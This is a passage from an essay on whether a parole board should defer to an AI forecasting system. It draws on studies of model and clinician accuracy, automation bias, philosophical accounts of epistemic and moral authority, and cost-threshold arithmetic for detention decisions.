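A study of real patients found a smaller gap. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced hospital doctors the written records of 76 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. Other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. With only the information available when the patient arrived, the model gave the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in 67 per cent of cases, against 55 and 50 per cent for the two doctors. Later in the patients' stay, when the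 records held more information, the model reached 82 per cent and the doctors 70 to 79, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the doctors had only the records, they couldn't use anything they might have noticed by looking at the patient.

On images, by contrast, radiologists have done better than models. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 50 difficult scans. Qualified radiologists got 83 per cent right, trainees 45 per cent and the best model, GPT-5, 30 per cent. Within months a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed the trainees with 51 per cent. A board that relied on either the 80 per cent or the 30 per cent to decide whether "AI is better than doctors" would be misled, because the answer depends on the task, the doctors and when the test was run.

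A machine's record also depends on who describes the case. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, found that language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of tests when given a complete written scenario. Members of the public who discussed the same scenarios with the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases.

Forecasting is closer to what a parole board does. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people give the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have had access to the answers. The test uses the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

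In October 2025 the institute gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101 after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, did better, at 0.081. The best models had already overtaken the general public. Extending the trend, the institute expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. But parole board members aren't superforecasters, so a model that is less accurate than superforecasters might still be more accurate than the board.

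### From formulas to language models

The older research doesn't support following the board's new language model, though an official might combine the two bodies of evidence and argue that seventy years of research show machines predict better than people. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if it gave precisely reproducible predictions. A language model, as people ordinarily use it, is more like the clinicians than the formulas that outperformed them, in that it may give different answers to the same question on different days or change its forecast because someone reworded the file.

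A ministry can remove some of the difference by keeping one version of the model, giving it the same instructions for every prisoner, and averaging several answers. Averaging cancels accidental variation, much as Goldberg's formulas cancelled the psychologists' lapses, but it leaves any error the model makes every time.

Some of the older lessons still apply. Experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and there is no reason to trust a model's confident tone any more. The research also offers a comparison that officials tend to forget, a simple tally of age, offence and previous convictions. The board should test the language model against this tally as well as against its own members. If the tally is equally accurate, the board can use it and tell a prisoner exactly how it arrived at his score.

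Dawes's division of labour suggests that a language model could instead read long files and code the facts, such as whether a prisoner has somewhere to live, which a fixed formula would then combine. The board would have to check the coding, but this is much easier than checking a forecast because a clerk can read the same file.

### Checking the official's figures

The record the official originally cited was 70 correct forecasts in 100 for the system, against 60 for the board. He should first say how many of the 100 prisoners reoffended. If 30 did, predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right 70 times, and the system's score would be no evidence of skill. In Pennsylvania, where about a quarter of the parolees failed, the same prediction would have been right about 75 per cent of the time.

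The board should also look at the cases on which it and the system disagreed, since the cases on which they agreed can't show which is more accurate. Suppose both forecast the same 100 prisoners and disagreed on 30. If the system got 70 right overall and the board 60, the system must have been right on 20 of those 30 and the board on 10. Even if the two were equally good, one would lead by at least that much about one time in ten. A lead of 10 in 100 is therefore decent evidence but not proof, and it would be worth waiting for a few hundred more cases.

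Even a large record can mislead, and there are four things to check.

Meehl required both sides to work from the same data, because otherwise a better score might only reflect better information. That is the right rule for finding out who combines facts better. A board deciding whether to rely on a system needs to compare its members, with everything they normally see, to the system, with everything it normally gets. The Pennsylvania interviewers did worse than the formula even though they had more information, which makes that result stronger evidence for the formula.

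A formula fitted to old cases will match them better than it matches new ones, because it partly fits chance features of the old cases. Bishop and Trout's favourite example is a formula that uses the weather to predict the price of mature Bordeaux and accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in price. Anatoly Vorobey, commenting on *Statistical Prediction Rules Out-Perform Expert Human Judgments*, checked how the predictions of the formula's makers turned out. They had predicted that 1986 would be a poor vintage, and according to one newspaper report, the worst of the decade. In auction prices from around 2004 for five leading châteaux, it was often the second or third best. Vorobey's check was informal, and the makers' praise for 1989 and 1990 held up better, but it was the right kind of test. The official's 100 cases should be ones that the system's makers never used, preferably from the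 board's own prisons.

Testing the machine's record requires a trustworthy measure of the right answer. Nobody observes reoffending directly, so the records show arrests, convictions and breaches of parole. Dawes and colleagues note that recorded offences are a small minority of those committed. If the police watch one district more closely, former prisoners who live there will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A system that learned from arrests will then predict arrests well, and the official will report this as success in predicting crime.

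The record also leaves out everyone the board refused to release. Perhaps the Pennsylvania interviewers were good at spotting the most dangerous men, who stayed in prison and so never appeared in the results. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics have to invent a new excuse for each study and offer no data to support it. That is a reasonable complaint about the literature as a whole, but it doesn't rule out the problem in a particular place.

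In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus trained a system on people whom New York's parole board had released between 2012 and 2015, then tested its forecasts on people whom the board had turned down and who later left prison when their sentences ended. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing the arrest rate. Using a better forecasting system may therefore mean fewer people in prison, though an official might assume the opposite.

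**Conditions that have not changed.** Everyone who relies on experience assumes that new cases will resemble old ones, but the board can look for specific reasons to doubt this. A new drug may have reached the city, or the government may have closed the hostels where released prisoners used to live. Dawes and colleagues answer that a formula can be re-estimated as results come in, whereas few clinicians track their own results. This is true, but reoffending takes years to measure, so after such a change the board will for a time be using a formula fitted to conditions that no longer hold.

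A commercial language model may also change. If the company replaces the version that produced the record, the board should test the new version before relying on it, using both the old test cases and recent ones that can't have been in its training data.

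## Deciding how much weight the machine's answer gets

Suppose a forecasting system passes all these checks. It was right in 90 per cent of several hundred recent cases, while a typical board member was right in 70 per cent. Both figures are invented and generously high. The member thinks a certain prisoner will stay out of trouble, but the system predicts that he will reoffend. Under the belief premise, she should adopt the system's answer because it is more likely to be right.

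But she had reasons for her own forecast. She could set them aside, a policy philosophers call preemption, or she could keep them and add the system's answer as a strong additional reason, which they call the total evidence view.

### The case for replacing your reasons

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, used preemption to explain political authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He imagined two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. The arbitrator bases her ruling on the reasons each side gives. If one of the two people later weighs the ruling together with those reasons, he counts the reasons twice, so he should let the ruling replace them.

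Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She held that when people conscientiously judge that an authority is more likely than they are to reach the truth about something, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons for and against. In a review also titled *Epistemic Authority*, Baril explains that Zagzebski argues that a person who reflects on how to get her beliefs is committed to believing some things on authority.

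The best argument for preemption concerns track records, and it also comes from Raz. Assume that the member's errors are unrelated to the system's. Then 100 typical cases divide up like this:

| | Member right | Member wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

If she always takes the system's answer, she is right 90 times. Suppose she instead makes up her own mind, gives the system's answer some extra weight, and keeps her own answer in half of the 34 cases where they disagree. If she chooses that half no better than chance, she will be right in about 17 of the 34, which brings her total to about 80 with the 63 cases where both are right. Giving the system more weight brings her closer to 90, but she reaches 90 only if she always takes its answer.

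Raz assumed that she has no other relevant information. If she could tell which 7 of the 34 she was right about, she could keep her own answers in those cases and be right 97 times. Much of the dispute about preemption is over how often people can do something like this.

### Lange's objections

Lange applies the debate to AI systems that are reliably in a much better position than their users on some subject. He calls these systems artificial epistemic authorities, and uses "AI preemptionism" for the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons. He sees the view's appeal, since a machine doesn't get tired and may improve much faster than a human expert. But he raises three objections adapted from the debate about human authorities, and thinks each applies even more strongly to machines.

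1. An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. Because a machine's record is impressive and its reasoning is hidden, users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
2. People who have learned to trust a bad authority may be unable to escape it, because preemption has them discard the reasons that would expose it. AI systems can also influence what their users read, and they lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can warn people about a human expert.
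3. A person who gives up her own reasons may get nothing in return. A human expert can usually explain herself at least in part, but an opaque system just returns an answer. A doctor who accepts its diagnosis then holds a belief that she can't account for.

The first objection is the most serious for the board. If the system's file omits the brother's offer of a home and a job, the system will still produce a forecast, and nothing in the forecast will show that the offer is missing.

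How much the second objection matters depends on the system. A formula for predicting reoffending doesn't control what a parole board reads, and court records eventually reveal at least some of its mistakes. The objection applies much more to a chatbot that someone consults about everything. Today's chatbots do express doubt, though not always where it is warranted.

The third objection partly fails, because Raz asked people only to stop acting on their own view of whether a ruling was correct, not to stop thinking about it. A board member could likewise write down her reasons and keep them for when the system fails, without letting them affect what she believes about this prisoner.

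Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the machine's output joins the user's other reasons. He turns this into a rule with four conditions. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, if any of them holds:

- Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself. For example, the prisoner is a fraudster and all the test cases were burglars.
- Reliability undermining: there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error, such as predicting too many crimes by older prisoners.
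- Conflicting authority: a person or system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as the brother's offer.

Otherwise, the user defers. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, though some narrow systems for reading medical images come close.

### Whether a preemptionist can accept the four conditions

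A preemptionist can easily accept domain mismatch and reliability undermining, because preemption replaces only the member's reasons for thinking that the prisoner will or won't reoffend, not her reasons for thinking that the system is good or bad at forecasting. The preemptionist can also accept conflicting authority, because the member can't let two authorities that contradict each other both replace her reasons.

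Novel evidence is harder to accommodate. The brother's offer is a reason to think the man won't reoffend, and preemption requires the member to set such reasons aside. Raz left some room for overruling an authority, because people can spot certain mistakes without redoing the work. For example, if exactly one number in a long column has a decimal fraction, the total can't be a whole number. Similarly, a member who knows that the prisoner died last week can reject a forecast that he will reoffend. The brother's offer isn't decisive in that way, but a preemptionist could reply that the system is an authority only on what follows from the file. Once the member knows something important that isn't in the file, the system may no longer be better placed than she is to make the forecast.

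Zagzebski's own test is more general. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, a reply to critics, Zagzebski (2017) held that people can test a belief only by whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in their minds, now and in the future. The critics had described a father who can't believe that his son died in war, despite a great deal of evidence, and who could restore harmony in his mind by dropping whatever conflicts with his hope. Zagzebski answered that he has to resolve the conflict in the most conscientious way, and that this way is sometimes obvious. A belief taken from a machine would have to pass the same test, and it could fail once the member learned about the brother.

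These replies save preemption by using all of a person's evidence to decide when it applies, which brings it very close to Lange's view. Lange's rule is also closer to preemption than its name suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, and the rule doesn't specify how far her remaining reasons should lower her confidence. Suppose she has a mild impression, formed from the same file the system used, that the prisoner has matured. A preemptionist would give this impression no weight once the user has the system's forecast, but on a thorough total evidence view it might deserve a little.

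### Taking over an expert's probability

Philosophers who work with probabilities have a precise way to describe deference. Let H be the claim that the prisoner will reoffend. A person treats a source as an expert about H if her own probabilities satisfy:

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

The upright bar means "given that". So if all she learns is that the expert's probability is 0.8, hers becomes 0.8 too.

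The formula is reasonable only if the expert's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If the system gives many prisoners an 80 per cent chance of reoffending and only 60 per cent of them reoffend, the member who hears "80 per cent" should defer to that record rather than to the printed number, and put the chance at 60 per cent.

In *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for treating someone as an expert. A database expert knows more than you do. An analyst expert may know no more, but is better at judging what a given body of evidence supports. For an analyst, the formula changes. If E is all of your evidence:

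P(H | E, and the expert's probability for H given E is x) = x

When you defer to an analyst, you adopt the opinion she would have about the prisoner if she had your evidence, rather than her actual opinion. A parole formula that uses the same file as the board is an analyst, because its advantage lies in combining the facts. A system with access to police records that the board never sees is a database expert as well.

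The distinction matters when you know something the expert doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gives the prisoner a 40 per cent chance of reoffending, and that 40 of every 100 prisoners with files like his do reoffend. Suppose also that relatives had offered a home and a job to 10 of those 40 and to 30 of the other 60. Of the 40 prisoners with such an offer, 10 reoffended, so the member who knows about the brother should believe 25 per cent. She would ignore what she knows about him if she kept the system's figure, and nearly all the other evidence if she relied only on her feeling about brothers.

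If she guesses how much a job offer matters, her corrected figure may be less accurate than the original 40 per cent. She may also count the same fact twice if the prisoner's brother made the offer because of close family ties that the system already has on file. Lange suggests giving the machine the missing reason and asking for an updated assessment, as one should with an analyst. This works only if the system has learned how much such offers matter, which it can't have done if its makers never collected data about them.

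The formulas also help with the dispute about preemption. If the system's forecast correctly reflects all of the member's evidence, her own reasons make no further difference once she knows the forecast. A member who weighs her total evidence correctly will then believe the same thing as a preemptionist. Their beliefs differ when she has evidence that the system lacks, or when the system makes mistakes that she can sometimes catch.

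### What agreement and disagreement are worth

The member who was right 70 per cent of the time can sometimes catch the system's mistakes, because her errors are unrelated to its own. Suppose that before anyone gives an opinion, the prisoner is as likely to reoffend as not, and that both she and the system are equally accurate whichever way the case turns out. If they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. The chance that they are right is:

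(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the system is:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

She should therefore accept the system's verdict even when she disagrees with it, but with 79 per cent confidence instead of 90. A preemptionist would accept the same verdict but stay at 90 per cent throughout, which is too high when she disagrees with the system and too low when she agrees. His Brier score is 0.090 and hers is about 0.084, where lower is better. The improvement is small, but it would matter if the board needed to be 85 per cent sure.

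Christoph Jäger criticised Zagzebski partly on these grounds in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). He thought preemption goes especially wrong when a person and an authority already share a belief. The member who agrees with the system had her own reasons for the forecast, and replacing them with the system's word leaves her with less support than she had. In *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), Sarah Wright objected more broadly that Raz's argument about political authority doesn't carry over to belief, because the two kinds of authority are too different. One difference that seems important here is that a person either obeys an order or doesn't, but can hold a belief with more or less confidence.

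A board also has more than one member. If two members disagree with the system and reached their views independently, the chance that the system is right falls to about 62 per cent. With three it falls to about 41 per cent:

(0.9 × 0.3³) / (0.9 × 0.3³ + 0.1 × 0.7³) = 0.0243 / 0.0586 ≈ 0.41

So three people who are each much less accurate than the machine can together have good reason to reject its answer. The belief premise fails here if it applies to them individually. It can survive if "whoever is less likely to be right" treats the group as one party, since the three together are then more likely to be right than the machine.

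But members who sit in the same room and read the same report are hardly ever independent. If a member just repeats the system's prediction, her agreement adds nothing, and the chance that they are right stays at 90 per cent. If she repeats it half the time and judges for herself the other half, agreement raises the figure only to about 92 per cent. Jennifer Lackey argued in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. That fits these numbers, because a member's opinion is extra evidence only to the extent that she judged for herself. A board that wants its members' opinions to add information should have them write down their forecasts before they see the system's.

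The result also depends on the even starting chances. Suppose instead that a quarter of the 2,000 prisoners, or 500, will reoffend. The system correctly flags 450 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the other 1,500, so 75 per cent of its 600 predictions of reoffending are right. The member disagrees with 135 of the 450 correct flags and 105 of the 150 wrong ones. The system is right in only 56 per cent of those disagreements, even though its accuracy across all prisoners is still 90 per cent.

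If the board keeps good records, it doesn't need to assume independence, because it can count how often the system was right when the two disagreed. If the official's original system was right about 20 of the 30 prisoners on whom it and the board disagreed, its chance of being right in a disagreement is about 67 per cent.

### When people combine their judgement with a machine's

These calculations describe someone who gives the machine's answer exactly the right weight, and real people may fall far short of that. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's answer.

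On average, people with AI did considerably better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. How well the combination did depended heavily on which of them was better alone.

| Better performer alone | Combination compared with that performer |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.46 standard deviations better |
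| The AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If this hypothesis is right, the people who would gain most from a machine's answer are the worst at deciding how much weight to give it.

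The bird results still show that weighing the two sources can work, because nobody could have reached 90 per cent by following either one alone. But a board that consults a system because the system is better than its members is in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews.

Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference in the pooled results. The experiments also predate most of today's models, and they may not resemble AI use at work, where people can get to know a system over months. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses the same evidence and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to learning. People who get no chance to learn can't adapt how they work with the machine. Parole boards also get little chance to learn, because their feedback is slow.

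In the older research, clinicians who saw a formula's answer and could overrule it did worse than the formula, and later work with language models has found a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the gap may reflect how skilfully people questioned the model, but the doctors with access to it would have scored better by copying its answers.

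### Following a machine into its mistakes

Several experiments have tested whether people notice when a machine's advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could choose whether to consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

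The averages include the three cases where the advice was sound. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the gap in the other three must have been about 23 points. But every doctor in the trial had access to advice, so we can't tell whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to judge why hospital patients had severe breathing trouble, first without help and then with predictions from an AI model. The clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model that also explained its predictions, but fell by 11.3 points, to 61.7 per cent, with a deliberately biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians who also saw the biased model's explanations reached 63.9 per cent, which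 wasn't a statistically significant improvement. Yet those explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Experience gives some protection against a machine's wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

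These results are alarming, but following planted errors doesn't prove that people trust machines too much. Someone who sensibly follows a source that is right nine times out of ten will follow it the one time it is wrong. The radiologists had just watched the system get ten out of ten cases right, so they had some reason to follow it until they saw it fail. Jabbour's result is better evidence of excessive trust, because the explanations gave the clinicians a reason to doubt the model and most of them made little use of the explanations.

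### "Cognitive surrender"

People can follow a machine's wrong answer even on problems they could check for themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. In the first experiment, participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time.

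Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and without forming their own. In a later experiment, they paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that participants rejected from 20 to 42 per cent.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
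|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Even with pay and feedback, people did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. They could have caught the error by working through the puzzle, so accepting it is stronger evidence of too little scrutiny than accepting a mistaken forecast would be. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77 per cent against 65 per cent), although about half its answers were wrong.

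But surrender did these people less harm than the name suggests. The chatbot was right about half the time, so averaging the last two columns gives their approximate overall accuracy. In the first experiment this was about 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for people without a chatbot. In the later experiment, unpaid participants also did better with the chatbot, and paid participants did about as well with it as without. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. It was a poor policy in the paid condition because participants could do better than the chatbot by themselves and had feedback that should have made this clear.

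### Advice from a chatbot in Kenya

Outside the laboratory, a machine often gives several suggestions instead of one answer. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half got access through WhatsApp to an AI business adviser built on GPT-4, and the other half got standard training guides. The published version reports no detectable effect on average revenues or profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

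The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while the stronger ones tended to choose advice that suited their own business. Subgroup estimates are less certain than the overall average, but this explanation fits the pattern in the hotel and bird experiments.

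Preemption would not have helped the weaker owners. They could replace their own reasons with the adviser's answer only if there was a single answer to adopt, and choosing among ten suggestions takes some of the judgement the adviser was meant to supply.

### Letting a formula do the weighing

The experiments give the track-record argument considerable support. When a machine is clearly better at a task, people who weigh its answers against their own judgement often do worse than they would by simply accepting those answers. So the total evidence view can be right about what a perfect reasoner would believe and still be poor advice for a tired board member.

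These experiments don't show that preemption is safe. A strict preemptionist would have adopted every planted error, whereas the participants rejected some. Lange's conditions would help if users could tell when they applied, but the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had evidence of bias on the screen and mostly couldn't use it. A bias is much easier to find by examining hundreds of forecasts after the fact than by looking at one patient or prisoner.

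Warnings can help with individual cases. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors planted in three of the six cases. Half were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw a traffic light showing how reliable its answer on each case seemed. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Three other language models produced the traffic light ratings, so the doctors were still relying on machines to find ChatGPT's mistakes, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

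The board could also keep the total evidence view but no longer have its members do the weighing. Each member would write down a forecast before seeing the system's, and a clerk would combine the forecasts using the record of how often each source had been right, including when they disagreed. Members would contribute what they noticed without having to decide how far to trust themselves. This needs a large enough record, and members would still have to judge facts like the brother's offer until the board had counted enough of them. But the method resembles the mechanical prediction that did so well in Meehl's comparisons, with people's opinions among the data.

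In the invented example, the calculation implies that if half of prisoners like this one reoffend, the member who disagrees with the system should change her mind and be about 79 per cent confident that he will reoffend. If only a quarter do, she should be about 56 per cent confident, even though the system is right 90 per cent of the time.

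## Deciding who should make the decision

Suppose the board and the official now agree that the prisoner has a 30 per cent chance of reoffending, and suppose the system that produced this figure is right more often than the board's members are. The figure isn't, by itself, a reason to release him or to keep him in prison. The official nevertheless relies on the decision premise to conclude that the system should decide.

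### The same forecast, opposite decisions

The board can make two mistakes. It can detain a man who would have stayed out of trouble, or release one who goes on to commit a crime. Let a be the cost of wrongly detaining someone, b the cost of wrongly releasing someone, and p the chance that he will reoffend. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

Detain: (1 − p) × a

Release: p × b

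Detaining costs less when (1 − p)a < pb, which means:

p > a / (a + b)

The forecast for this man is 30 per cent. If wrongly releasing someone is four times as bad as wrongly detaining someone (b = 4a), the threshold is 20 per cent and the board should detain him. If the two mistakes are equally bad (b = a), the threshold is 50 per cent and the board should release him.

If a board detains everyone above a certain risk, we can also use the formula to calculate how it must be weighing the two mistakes.

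| The board detains above | What this implies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Wrongly releasing someone is 19 times as bad |
| 20% | Wrongly releasing someone is 4 times as bad |
| 50% | The two mistakes are equally bad |
| 91% | Wrongly detaining someone is 10 times as bad |

The last row uses the ratio of the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was discussing trials, and parole concerns people already convicted, so a board needn't adopt his figure. Still, thoughtful people could defend very different thresholds.

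The board can learn from records how often burglars reoffend and what their victims lose, but not how many burglaries are as bad as imprisoning a harmless man for a year.

The official may answer that his system gives a plain yes or no, so nobody has to choose a threshold. In that case somebody has already chosen one. A system that answers "he will reoffend" whenever the risk is above 50 per cent treats the two mistakes as equally bad. So does anyone who compares the system with the board by counting correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both judge the same 100 prisoners:

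| | Wrongly released | Wrongly detained | Right | Cost if b = a | Cost if b = 4a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 10 | 5 | 85 | 15a | 45a |
| Board | 2 | 18 | 80 | 20a | 26a |

The system is right more often, but if wrongly releasing someone is four times as bad as wrongly detaining them, the board's mistakes do much less harm. Following the decision premise would therefore mean letting the wrong party decide. The system's makers could fix this by lowering its threshold, and it might then beat the board on both measures, but someone would first have to tell them the values of a and b.

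### Could a machine be right about values?

Perhaps the machine could work out a and b as well. Bostrom's principle covers ethics along with everything else, and a superintelligence might weigh freedom against safety better than any parole board.

Moral deference means adopting a moral view purely on another's word, and many philosophers find it strange. Hills (2013) explains in *Moral Testimony* that nobody minds if you take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because she says so. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Sarah McGrath made this into a puzzle for moral realists, who think there are moral facts. If there are, it isn't obvious why people shouldn't defer to whoever knows them best.

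Hills answers that people should aim at moral understanding, not only at true moral beliefs. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must be able to explain why in her own words and work out what follows in similar cases. She can't usually acquire these abilities by being told the answer, just as she can't learn to swim from a description. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills allows exceptions, and discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and should have believed the women who could see it.

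David Enoch defends deference more strongly in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they must sometimes defer to someone more likely to be right. He thinks deference still seems fishy because moral judgements usually come with emotions about the particular thing that is good or bad, such as a man's suffering, and someone who merely accepts a verdict may lack those emotions.

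Others take positions in between. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a service that answers moral questions the way a search engine answers factual ones. He allows that people who couldn't find the answer otherwise might almost always be right to use it, though it would have been better to know without asking. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, thinks how people first get a moral belief matters less than how they keep it. There is little wrong with learning from someone else that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, but it is disappointing to have no other reason for believing it twenty years later.

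Enoch's argument is stronger when a decision affects someone else. Hills and Howell mostly describe what deference does to the person who defers, but a prisoner gains nothing from a board member's moral understanding if her mistaken values keep him in his cell. If the board knew that a machine weighed freedom against safety better than its members did, their wish to think for themselves would be a poor reason to ignore it.

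It is unclear how the board could know this. It can look up who reoffended in court records, but it has no record of which values were correct. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to build a program that gives moral advice. A medical ethicist rated how strongly four duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy, applied in each of several cases, and said what the doctor should do. The program then derived a rule that would reproduce her answers. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict what its trainer would say, and the choice of trainer would largely determine the advice.

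A machine can still help with values without being an authority on them. Suppose a program finds that the board has been detaining burglars above a 20 per cent risk and fraudsters above 40 per cent. The formula implies that the board has been treating the wrongful release of a burglar as 4 times as bad as wrongful detention, but the wrongful release of a fraudster as only 1.5 times as bad. The members may have a good reason for this, or they may never have noticed it. Either way, they can check the arithmetic themselves, so they don't have to trust the program.

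### What a high rating for moral advice measures

Several experiments seem to show that machines are already good at ethics. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

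The word "perceived" in the title matters because the raters had no answer key, so the result shows only which advice people preferred. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with some skepticism, given how hard the dilemmas are.

There is also some evidence that people respond to style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them, and they rated GPT-4's higher than the human ones on most measures. Undergraduates had written the human evaluations, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the model's advantage to its writing style.

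If people preferred the model's advice because its reasons were better, the reasons should affect whether they follow it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave people advice from ChatGPT and then asked them whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced them about as much without an argument as with one. The same was true of advice that supposedly came from a human moral adviser, so the problem isn't limited to machines. People may follow the advice because it gives them a way out of a dilemma.

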